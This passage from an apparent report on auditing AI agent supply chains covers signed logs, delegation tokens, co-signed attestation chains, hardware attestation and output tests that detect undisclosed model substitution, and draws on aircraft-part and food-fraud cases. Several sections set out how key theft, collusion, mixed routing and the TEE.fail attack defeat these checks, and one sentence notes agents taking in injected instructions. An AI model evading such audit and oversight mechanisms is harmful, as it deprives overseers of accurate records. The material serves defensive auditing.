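Storage is probably the smallest cost. It grows quickly if every entry contains the full input, because the agent's conversation gets longer at each step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one ends with a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Saving the whole conversation at every step takes about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes at four bytes per token. A team of 1,000 such agents would fill about 20 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it in later entries would reduce that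 to about 0.4 gigabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem, because medical details could also leak from a log that holds full inputs. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a shared log could hold only a hash of each text, which is a short code computed from it, while the text itself stays somewhere more restricted. An auditor who later obtains the text can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the text. Even an entry with only a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when.

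The identifier that links the records creates another risk, because companies could use it to track a person's activity across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. B's instructions to its agents may have taken months to develop, and its log could reveal its suppliers, its methods and how busy it is. If a chain of names were attached to each request, C's operator would also learn who B's customers are. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that the company sending a request replace these names with a code before the request leaves the company, and that only the sender keep the key. An auditor who found this code in C's records would need help from B, the company under audit, to connect it to the insurer.

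The insurer could meet some of B's objections by having an auditor read the log under a duty of confidentiality and report only the breaches. B has a weaker case for keeping its subcontractors' names secret, because European law already expects the insurer to have the names of those that handle personal data.

Reviewers' time may be the largest expense. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing a random sample of 36 of the insurer's claims would take more than 16 hours, and reviewing all 1,000 would take about 460. Checking who handled a claim should be much quicker than working out who made a mistake, because software can compare every callee in the log with the approved list in seconds. Reviewers can then look into the names that don't match and the work that the log can't account for.

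## Signed proof of who authorized and produced what

Checking the names in a log against an approved list works only if the names are accurate, and the company that wrote the log could have entered any names it liked. An attestation is a signed statement by an identifiable party that a specific fact is true, so someone is answerable for the entry. Airlines rely on attestations for engine parts, and a recent fraud shows how paper attestations can fail.

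### Forged certificates for aircraft parts

A new engine part comes with an Authorised Release Certificate, in which an inspector at an approved company certifies that the part matches an approved design. The certificate lists the company, the inspector and a unique tracking number. The company must keep a copy, so a buyer can ask the company whether a certificate is real.

From January 2019 to July 2023, a British parts broker called AOG Technics sold parts with forged certificates. Most of its parts were for the CFM56, an engine used in Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks* (Picken, 2026) describes how the company's director, Jose Zamora, made the forgeries. An employee of TAP Air Portugal emailed him copies of about 140 apparently genuine certificates, and he changed some of the details. From April 2020 he made his own, using editable files from a graphic designer.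 He also forged shipping papers to suggest that he had bought parts directly from Safran, which makes the CFM56 with GE Aerospace, and invented employees to make his company look bigger.

TAP's engine shop began buying from AOG in April 2022 and received more than 34,000 parts with forged certificates. In June 2023, TAP was discussing the correct configuration of a damper with Safran, the engine's manufacturer, and mentioned that it also had some dampers from AOG. TAP sent Safran the certificate details, and Safran replied that the supposed signatory did not work there. About three weeks later, Safran confirmed that the certificates for TAP's other AOG parts were forged too.

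The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how an airline asked Safran whether a part was authentic. In the judge's more detailed account, the question came up almost by chance. In both accounts, asking the named issuer exposed the fraud almost at once, but by then AOG had used forged certificates for more than four years.

In August 2023, regulators recommended the same check to the whole industry. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, an alert from the EU's aviation safety agency, asked companies to look for parts that came from AOG "either directly or indirectly" and to contact the organisation named on each certificate. The UK CAA's *Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2023) gave British companies the same advice.

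The parts had spread well beyond AOG's own customers. AOG sold 60,234 parts with forged certificates to 50 customers, including repair shops and other brokers. TAP had fitted AOG parts to 52 engines, some belonging to other airlines. American Airlines never bought from AOG but found 28 affected engines and spent about $29.2 million dealing with them. Aviation Week's *How To Eliminate Unapproved Parts In Aviation* puts the total at more than a hundred engines. The Serious Fraud Office estimated the losses at £39.3 million, counting only some of the affected companies.

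Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. A Portuguese investigation was still open then, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* (2025). In February 2026 the court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison. Sky News' *Ex-techno DJ jailed for selling £7m worth of fake plane parts* (2026) adds that he can't be a company director for eight years and that legal action to recover the proceeds of the crime was due later in the year.

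Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy. The judge replied that without genuine certificates, nobody could know whether the parts were new or met the standard. The forgeries proved that Zamora had lied about where the parts came from, but not that the parts were faulty.

Manufacturers and airlines have since begun to replace paper certificates. GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) reports that 70% of surveyed companies had taken steps towards digital certificates or similar tools. The survey included members of the coalition that recommended the change, so the share across the industry may be lower. GE Aerospace is also introducing a tool that checks a signatory's identity, employment and authority to sign, which would have caught the certificate that exposed AOG.

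### What hashes and signatures add to paper

A hash is a short code that can stand in for a text in a log. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good method, nobody can practically find two texts with the same hash. A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, usually from the message's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message and that someone holding the private key made it.

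Digital signatures would have made Zamora's method much harder. If he had altered a signed certificate, the signature would no longer have matched, and any buyer could have detected the change without contacting Safran. But he also sometimes reused one certificate for several sales of the same type of part. A signature doesn't prevent this, because a copy of a signed certificate is as valid as the original, so someone could send a genuine certificate for one bag of bolts with a different bag.

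Text is easier to protect than bolts. An attestation for a translation can include the translation's hash, so it won't match any other text. It can also include a nonce, a random number used only once, so a checker who keeps a list of past nonces will notice if someone presents the same attestation again.

Hashes can also make a log tamper-evident. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. Whoever keeps the log could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, so someone else has to hold a copy of a recent hash or sign the entries as they appear.

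For AI agents, attestations can cover four different facts:

| Fact | Who signs | Example from the insurer's job | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone granted permission | The party that granted it | The insurer lets A read 1,000 claims | What A did with the permission |
| Someone approved a handoff | One or both of the companies involved | A gives 300 claims to B | Whether B passed any of them on |
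| A company released this exact text | The software that runs the company's agent | B returns 300 translations | Who or what wrote them |
| A particular program ran on a particular kind of processor | The processor | B starts its translation program | Whether the program is any good |

### Tokens that carry permission

Programs usually prove they have permission by presenting an access token, a piece of data that a service checks before granting access. Suppose the insurer keeps the claims on its own server and A wants B's agent to read 300 of them. An ordinary token might identify only the insurer's claims department, so the server's records would not show that B's agent read the claims.

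Since 2020, the OAuth standard for account access has had an extension called token exchange that can fix this. B's agent exchanges its existing token for a new one at an authorization server. The new token identifies the claims department and, in a separate field, the party acting for it. These fields can nest, so the token can show that B is acting for A, which is acting for the insurer. But under the standard, a service should base its decision only on the current actor and treat the earlier names as information. The authorization server also has to be reachable at every exchange, which is difficult when the companies in a chain use different ones.

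A stricter kind of token carries limits that a holder can tighten but not loosen. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. The insurer could give A a token to read 1,000 claims until Friday, and A could derive one for B that covers only claims 701–1,000 and expires tonight. When B's agent tries to open a claim, the server checks every step in the chain and refuses if any step grants more than the one before. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) works this way. If the insurer's token also restricts who may receive a derived token, B can't make a valid token for model C.

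This would stop C from opening the insurer's files, but B's agent can still read the 80 claims with its own valid token and paste the text into a request to C. The insurer's server would correctly record B reading 300 claims.

### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

In *HDP*, Dalugoda (2026) proposes a protocol in which a token records a person's approval and stays with the job. Dalugoda works for Helixar, a company that publishes free software for using the protocol. The first part of the token identifies the person and states in ordinary language what they authorized. It also records how sensitive the data are, whether agents may send anything over the network and, optionally, how many handoffs they may make. The issuer signs all of this, so any later change breaks the signature.

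Each agent that receives the job then adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it is about to do. The signature on each entry covers the original approval and all earlier entries. A recipient can check the chain offline, using only the issuer's public key, the current time and a session identifier. According to Dalugoda, checking ten handoffs takes less than 2 milliseconds, and the token is about 4 to 8 kilobytes.

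The token records limits but doesn't enforce most of them. If the insurer's approval rules out sending data to other companies, the software that runs B's agent still has to block the transfer. The exception is the limit on handoffs, which is checked when the token is verified. With a limit of two, entries for A and B would pass but a third for C would fail, so B has a reason not to add C's entry.

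B can easily leave out the final handoff because no later signature covers the last entry in the chain. If B deletes that entry or never records it, the shorter chain is still valid. A later signature would expose the removal of an entry from the middle.

The version that Dalugoda describes also uses the issuer's key for every signature, so an entry for B shows that the issuer's system recorded a handoff to B but doesn't show that B agreed to it. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in the next version. The protocol also has no way to cancel a token early. Tokens expire after 24 hours by default, so an insurer that stopped trusting B at noon might have to wait until the next morning for the token to expire.

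Few agents use signatures of any kind. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which examined 30 agent systems on the market and found only one, ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests cryptographically.

### Three ways to link a chain of records

HDP assumes that nobody steals the issuer's key. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) consider what happens if someone steals the key of a company in the chain. Their design must work between companies that share no central authority or public log, and for handoffs that nobody planned in advance.

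In this design, the agent never handles a signing key. The deployer's runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes on its output, hashes each output and signs a record containing the hash. The record also identifies the deployer and the parent record, and includes a nonce, an expiry time and the number of steps back to the start of the chain. Because the agent has no key, one that has picked up malicious instructions from a web page or document may still produce harmful text, but it can't sign that text as someone else's.

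Liu and Yu compare three ways to link each record to its parent. Here A is the parent and B the child.

In a signed linked list, B's record includes the hash of A's record, and B signs the result:

B's signature on [B's record + hash of A's record]

The Merkle variant replaces that hash with a single code for the whole chain so far. A program hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one code remains. Someone can then prove that a record belongs to a long chain without showing all of it. In a chain of eight records, three hashes are enough. The shorter proof doesn't help an auditor looking for missing handoffs, who needs to see the whole chain anyway.

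In the third design, both companies sign the same statement about the handoff:

A's signature and B's signature on [hash of A's record + B's record]

Liu and Yu call this a signed directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of records whose links never form a loop. The second signature is necessary only when work passes between companies. B's signature is enough for a handoff between two of its own agents.

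As long as all the keys stay secret, each design reveals when someone has removed a record from the middle of a chain, moved a record to a different chain or changed a record that later ones refer to. Signatures alone would not be enough, because if each company signed its record without linking it to another, the remaining records would still look valid after someone removed one from the middle.

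### What a thief can do with B's key

Suppose A sends B the usual 300 claims on Monday, and a thief copies B's signing key on Tuesday. To get the insurer to pay some fraudulent claims, the thief writes 50 false translations of medical reports. The thief then creates a record that names A's record as its parent, so that the translations look like part of A's job.

With the signed linked list, the insurer's software checks B's signature, which is valid because the thief has the real key. It then checks that the new record contains the correct hash of A's record, which it does, because A's record isn't secret and anyone with a copy can compute its hash. So the software accepts the false translations as work that A ordered. The Merkle variant fails the same way, since the thief can recompute the code for the whole chain and sign it with B's key.

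With the co-signed record, the software also checks for A's signature on this particular handoff. The thief doesn't have A's key, and copying A's signature from Monday's record won't work because it covers the hash of Monday's translations and Monday's nonce, so the software rejects the record.

Liu and Yu prove that this holds in general. A thief with only B's key would have to forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash to create a false handoff from A, and both are practically impossible with current methods. The same thief always succeeds against the other designs.

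The proof depends on A signing only handoffs it made. A thief with B's key could pose as B and ask A's server to sign the 50 translations. If the server signs any request made with B's key, the extra signature adds no protection, so A has to check each request against its own list of orders.

Co-signing also protects against a dishonest B, which has B's key, just as the thief does, and might falsely claim that A had approved a job. B would have to produce A's signature to support that claim, whereas with a linked list the insurer would have to decide whether to believe A or B.

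Other thefts have different consequences:

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's | Naming A as the parent of a job A never gave | Accepted | Rejected |
| A's | Changing A's record after B's record refers to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One company's | Rewriting the latest records in a run that involves only that company | Accepted | Accepted |
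| A's and B's | Inventing a handoff from A to B | Accepted | Accepted |

The extra signature requires A's server to be online, and the handoff fails if the server refuses or takes too long to answer. A also signs only after B has finished the work, because the statement A signs includes the hash of B's output. A can refuse to accept translations it didn't order, but by then B, or whoever B hired, has already read the claims.

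### How well the design worked in tests

Liu and Yu first gave their software 27,000 altered chains, and it rejected all of them. They point out that this tests the software, not the underlying cryptography. If the software had accepted a chain, the programmers would most likely have forgotten a check.

In their laptop tests, checking the links took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed record. These times do not include other necessary checks, such as whether the text matches its hash.

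A more realistic test ran on one computer with separate programs for the parent, the child and a tool. The parent found the child through the Agent2Agent protocol and gave it a task. The child called the tool, and a small language model wrote the answer. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Average time per task | Size of the evidence | Result of a false claim made with only the child's key |
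|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | None | No way to check |
| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed record | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed the full check. They took 5.5% longer than tasks without evidence, but some of the difference must come from ordinary variation between runs, because tasks with the linked list took even longer although it requires less work. The time spent on the evidence itself is a better guide. Creating the co-signed record took about 12 milliseconds and checking it about 17, compared with 681 for the model to write its answer.

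Liu and Yu ran the co-signed design on three rented Amazon servers in separate data-centre zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed. Creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 5.0. The software rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a cancelled key, and it issued no record when the parent refused to sign. At that speed, the insurer could check separate records for all 1,000 claims in about five seconds.

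Computing overhead is therefore unlikely to be a serious objection, although the cloud timings leave out encrypted connections and the services that companies use to protect their keys. The tests are much weaker evidence of how the design would work between real companies. Liu and Yu controlled every server, so the tests included no delays from parents whose staff were unavailable and no disputes between companies over what one had ordered from the other. The prototype also has no procedure for replacing old keys or telling everyone that a key has been stolen. It signs one output at a time without recording the order of outputs in a session.

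Someone also has to decide whose keys to accept. Liu and Yu assume a controlled register of deployers, because an attacker who could join freely would look like any other company. The insurer already keeps a similar list of approved companies. If the register contains only the keys of A and B, and B supplies a record signed by C's operator, that record will fail the check.

### What a processor can prove

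Liu and Yu also have to trust B's runtime to sign only what B's agent released, because B controls that software and could change it. Hardware attestation is meant to reduce this dependence on B's honesty.

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved. If the program creates its own signing key inside the isolated area, the insurer can also tell which later messages the program sent.

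Suppose B runs an approved open-weight model this way, and the program signs each translation together with the original claim and the instructions it received. The 80 translations from C would have no signature, so the insurer would notice them. The program has to sign the instructions too, because otherwise B could give the approved model C's translation and ask it to repeat the text word for word. The insurer could also encrypt the claims so that only the approved program can read them. B then couldn't send C readable claims, and on a busy day it would have to admit that it was out of capacity.

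This is the strongest evidence any of these methods can offer about who did the work, but it depends on the isolation holding. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the data passing between them. They used it to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors, including keys that let them forge attestations. They also showed that the attack undermines the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most large models.

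The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope for these protections. That limit is reasonable for many uses, but it matters more in an audit, because a vendor that owns its servers has physical access to them and may have something to hide. The insurer could require B to rent machines from a large cloud company, which would keep B's staff away from the hardware, but the insurer would then have to trust the cloud company.

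An attestation also covers only the software that the processor measured. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about workload identity, in which a company's systems check a running program and give it a short-lived certificate. The certificate shows that a trusted program is running, but not what it will do next. An agent's behaviour is especially hard to predict because it depends on the text the agent reads as well as its code. If the approved program is allowed to contact other services, the agent inside it could still send a claim to C. The insurer therefore needs an expert to examine what the program can do, and must approve a new hash after every update.

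Many of the best models run only on their developers' servers. If B uses one of these, B can attest to its own software but not to the developer's, so the insurer would need a separate attestation from the developer.

### Valid signatures on an incomplete record

Without attested hardware, B can hide C and still sign everything correctly. B's runtime receives 80 translations from C, adds them to B's own 220 and signs the hash of all 300. The signature proves that B released those texts, as Liu and Yu designed it to, but not that B's model wrote them. The step count in B's record doesn't reveal C either, because it covers only the steps before B, and C would have come after.

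A's signature on B's record doesn't help either, since A may not know about C. If A does know, A and B can agree to leave C out and both sign. Co-signing protects each company from false claims by the other, but it doesn't protect the insurer if they collude.

The insurer can at least make it harder for B to stay silent about C. It could require B to sign a statement for every translation naming the model that produced it, and refuse to pay for any translation without one. B would then have to name C or sign a false statement. If the insurer later found C through billing records or a former employee, B could not easily blame a gap in its log. Similarly, aviation buyers pay less for parts without certificates, which was why Zamora needed forgeries. The judge's account of his fraud included 197 false certificates that were on his own devices.

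Signatures also don't show whether the work is good. If B's approved model drops a "not" from a medical report, the translation can still carry valid signatures from A, B and the processor, and the insurer will refuse a valid claim unless someone checks the translation.

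## Testing the product itself for signs of a hidden maker

A supplier can falsify certificates and logs, or sign a statement that leaves something out. An output test examines the finished product instead, so it can work even when every document is false.

The tester needs a reference sample, such as meat from a known species or text from a known model. Different makers' work must also differ in some way that remains in the finished product. The tester also has to know how often the test raises false alarms and how often it misses a real difference.

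### Horse DNA in beef products

In late 2012, the Food Safety Authority of Ireland tested 27 beef burger products for DNA from other animals. Ten contained horse DNA and 23 contained pig DNA. Most of the amounts were tiny, but one Tesco burger contained 29% as much horse as beef. After the authority published its results in January 2013, food companies began testing their own products. Findus tested 18 of its beef lasagnes and found that 11 contained between 60% and 100% horsemeat.

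The paperwork for the lasagnes described the meat as beef. Comigel, a French company, had supplied them from a factory in Luxembourg, using meat from another French company, Spanghero. Spanghero had bought the meat through traders from Romanian slaughterhouses, which said they had sold it as horse. In 2019 a Paris court convicted a Dutch meat trader and a former Spanghero director over the fraud.

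Horsemeat is well suited to an output test. Laboratories look for short stretches of DNA that horses have and cattle don't, and copy them until there is enough to measure. Reference samples are easy to get, and enough DNA usually survives cooking. The method can detect traces left by shared equipment, so when EU countries ran a joint round of tests in spring 2013, they counted only products with at least 1% horsemeat. They found horse in 193 of 4,144 tests (4.7%), and in 16 of 2,622 (0.6%) in a second round a year later.

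The same laboratories could have found horse meat years earlier, but few people had thought to test for it. A positive result didn't show who had added the meat, so investigators still had to trace it through invoices.

### Tracing cotton to Xinjiang

Cotton is a harder case because the tester has to identify where the plant grew, not its species. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, US customs presumes that anything made even partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, and bans its import unless the importer can show otherwise. A shirt sewn in Vietnam may contain Xinjiang cotton that passed through spinners and weavers in two other countries.

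Customs uses isotopic testing to check where the cotton in a garment was grown. Atoms of one element can be lighter or heavier, and the proportions in a plant depend partly on the local water, soil and climate. A laboratory measures these proportions in the garment and compares them with those in cotton of known origin. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importer Due Diligence Should Include Isotopic Testing, CBP Says* explains that customs uses the results to judge how risky a supply chain is and decide which cargo to screen. DNA tests can help identify the species or variety of cotton, but farmers in many countries grow the same varieties, and processing damages the DNA.

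US customs tests from May 2023 found Xinjiang cotton in 10 of 37 garments, according to Just Style's *Isotopic testing shows ten of 37 garments contain Xinjiang cotton*. With so few garments, the true rate could be from about 15% to 43% even if customs had picked them at random, which it probably didn't. The Financial Express' *US customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* reports that the agency didn't explain how it chose the garments, but had said earlier that it focuses on the highest-risk goods.

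Textile Insights' *19% Of US Garment Samples Have Banned Xinjiang Cotton* reports that researchers found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of the clothing, shoe and cotton swab samples they tested from US shops and websites. The result is a better guide to what shoppers buy, but the researchers didn't name the brands or retailers, and one of the organisations involved sells isotope tests.

Blending makes the results harder to interpret. Spinners often mix cotton from several places, and a blend's isotope measurement is roughly the average of the cottons in it, weighted by their shares. If Xinjiang cotton measures 20 on some scale and another region's cotton measures 30, a half-and-half blend would measure 25, which might match a third region that supplied none of it. A blend with 10% Xinjiang cotton would measure 29, which could easily pass as normal variation around 30. Measuring several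 elements helps, because a blend is less likely to match another region on all of them.

An importer can also challenge the reference samples by arguing that its cotton comes from a place they cover poorly. Cotton varies between fields and seasons, so a laboratory needs many samples from each region, and outsiders have difficulty collecting them in Xinjiang.

Customs has said that an isotope test alone isn't enough to clear a detained shipment, Just Style reports. Its 2026 guidance includes isotopic testing as a way to assess claims of origin and the risk that a supplier has mixed in other material, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The importer still needs complete records, and a gap in a single supplier's records can undermine a request for an exception.

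Testing capacity is limited too. Customs at first tested only 86 samples for $1.3 million, or about $15,000 each, according to Barnabi's *Testing reveals cotton sourced from forced labor in China available for purchase*. In April 2024 the US government announced plans to use the method more widely (background in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Advancing Work on Isotopic Testing for Forced Labor Enforcement*). But even with better equipment at three laboratories, the agency can't test all imports, according to customs guidance quoted in The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance*. In fiscal 2025 it stopped about 7,325 shipments of all kinds under the forced-labour law and released only about 6.5% of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Most of that enforcement probably depends on documents and the legal presumption, not on laboratory tests.

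### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Language models also leave traces in what they produce. Two models may both answer a question correctly but prefer different words, and these preferences show up over many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Their main version works as follows:

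1. The auditor chooses 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation.
2. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to the service and about ten times to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings. This gives about 250 answers from each.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
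4. The program averages these counts for pairs from the service, pairs from the trusted copy and mixed pairs. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If the sources are the same, the result should be close to zero.
5. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

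Suppose, for example, that the trusted copy, when asked for a colour, picks red 70% of the time and blue 30%, while the service does the reverse. Two answers from the trusted copy match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and so do two from the service. An answer from one matches an answer from the other only 42% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32.

With ten answers from each source, seven reds from one and three from the other would be weak evidence that the sources differ, because about 18% of random shuffles produce a gap at least that large. With 50 answers from each, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce a gap as large as 35 to 15.

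Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. They compressed some by storing the models' numbers less precisely, which reduces the computing power needed, and gave others a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across these alterations. When they swapped in a different model, the power was 100% for all pairs except some within Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75%.

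### How many services deviated

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, and all of its services passed. But the researchers didn't share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

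A deviation may mean that a company substituted another model, or that it compressed the right one or set it up differently. The size of the deviation doesn't show which of these happened, since one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

More recent audits have looked at resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow" services that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers, and audited three popular ones that covered the models they wanted to test.

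The researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Of the 24 model offerings they tested, 11 (46%) failed to match the advertised model, and another three matched it unusually poorly. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

The researchers also measured the tool's error rates on services they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If all 24 offerings had been honest, it should have flagged about one, so false alarms probably don't explain the 11 failures. But the researchers measured these rates on only three kinds of substitution, and the tool can identify only models in its library. The three services also don't represent the market, and four of the 17 had closed by the time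 the paper appeared.

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can mislead an auditor when most of the services tested are honest. If 2% of services substitute models, a test with these error rates will be correct for only 39% of the services it flags. The auditor should repeat the test or look for other evidence before accusing anyone.

Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee good answers, either. All three resellers' services passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model with its reasoning reduced to save money.

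Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers and also found unannounced substitutions. They compared bills with their own token counts and found that some prices differed from the advertised ones. They also held 25-turn conversations to test whether the services retained earlier information, and some did not.

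### Where the tests weaken

Small changes to a model are hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed models from the text of the originals, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same approach on unrelated models. Compression also barely changed scores on standard exams. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because models can rarely report their exact size or version. This weakness matters less for finding a hidden maker, because a compressed version of the approved model may still come from the approved company.

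Mixed routing, in which a vendor replaces only some of the answers, is a more serious problem because the unchanged answers dilute the evidence. When Cai and colleagues mixed a compressed model's answers with the original model's, the two-sample test did no better than chance if the compressed model supplied 20% or less of the answers.

Newer methods do better when the substitute is a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The method first adjusts for anything that makes the whole batch more or less surprising, such as a different randomness setting, and then counts the answers that still stand out. In one set of tests, an auditor would flag a service with more than seven such answers out of 200.

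With 10% of answers replaced and 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, two older tests caught nothing in the settings where the researchers compared them. One was by Gao and colleagues, and the other, described in *DiFR* (2025), ranks each answer from the service against about 100 from a trusted copy. Mei and colleagues were testing their own company's method, and they mixed in the substituted answers themselves. On longer answers, the method nearly always missed one version of the claimed model's previous release, even when that version supplied a quarter of them.

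Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, instead ask for random numbers or strings, because different models tend to produce different ones. Their method can estimate the share of requests that went to a substitute model, to within about 4 percentage points if they have already sampled that model. The number of requests they need is roughly inversely proportional to that share, so finding a substitute that handles 3% of requests takes about ten times as many as finding one that handles 30%.

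Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. They compare how often each option appears with how often it appeared in 1,000 earlier answers from a trusted source. An audit costs less than five cents for each of the four models they priced.

| Test | Requests | What the service replaced | Chance of detection |
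|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | about 250 | Every answer, with an altered version of the model | Median 77% |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Every answer, with another model | Over 99% for the four models studied most closely |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Set by a pilot study | 30% of answers | 85% on average, for models that differ enough |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | 10% of answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

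The tests can also flag honest services. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its settings or added instructions. Some small changes made their test reject an honest service often, and larger ones, such as giving the model a persona, made it reject GPT-6 Sol every time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell companies offering the same model apart in 14 of 15 pairs. Mei and colleagues kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 ordinary services by allowing for many legitimate settings, but their method usually flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions.

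Not every test works on closed models. The method of Mei and colleagues requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for their leading models. The method of Miao and colleagues instead uses reference answers from the developer's own service. It can therefore check a reseller against the developer but not the developer itself, and the reference answers become outdated when the developer updates the model.

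Multi-step work may remove the evidence altogether. All these audits examined answers that came straight from a service. In the insurer's case, A's agent turns B's translations into summaries, so the insurer reads text in the style of A's model. Some traces of model C might survive, such as an odd translation of a medical term, but rewriting would probably remove most of the word choices that these tests depend on. The best time to test is therefore before A's agent summarizes the translations, just as cotton is best tested before it is blended.

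### People who pass their work to a model

Output tests have also detected people delegating to AI. Researchers and companies pay online workers to write summaries, label data and answer surveys, often because they want a human's work.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical research. Other workers had done the same task years before ChatGPT existed, which gave the researchers an unusually good reference sample. They trained a classifier to distinguish those older summaries from ChatGPT's, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

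In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. It fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a model and made doing so harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on a research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. Some users may not have admitted it, so the true share could be higher.

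These studies involved writing, where a model saves a lot of effort, so the rates may be lower for other tasks. The reference samples are also getting old. People who read a lot of AI-written text may start to write more like it, and a classifier trained on older human writing could then wrongly label their writing as AI-written.

### Testing the insurer's translations

The insurer could require A to hand over B's original translations along with the summaries. If B's approved model has public weights and B discloses the exact instructions it gave the model, the insurer could apply Mei and colleagues' method to translations it has already received. This avoids the problem of an announced audit, because B produced the text before it knew about the test. The method would need recalibrating for medical translation, which the researchers didn't try.

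On the day that B sent out 80 of its 300 translations, C wrote 27% of the day's total. With 25% of answers replaced, the method's detection rate was at least 73% in 15 of the 16 settings. But if B does this only one day in five, C writes about 5% of the month's translations. With 5% of answers replaced, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending mainly on the substitute.

The insurer should therefore test each day's work separately, but more tests mean more chances for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 20 daily tests have an 18% chance of flagging an honest vendor at least once. At 6.9%, the chance is 76%. A positive result is a reason to check B's bills and logs for that day, but it doesn't show which of the 300 claims went to C.

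An output test also identifies only the model, not the company that ran it. If C's operator used the same public model as B with the same settings, C's translations would look like B's, and no test of the text could reveal that an unapproved company had read 80 people's medical claims.
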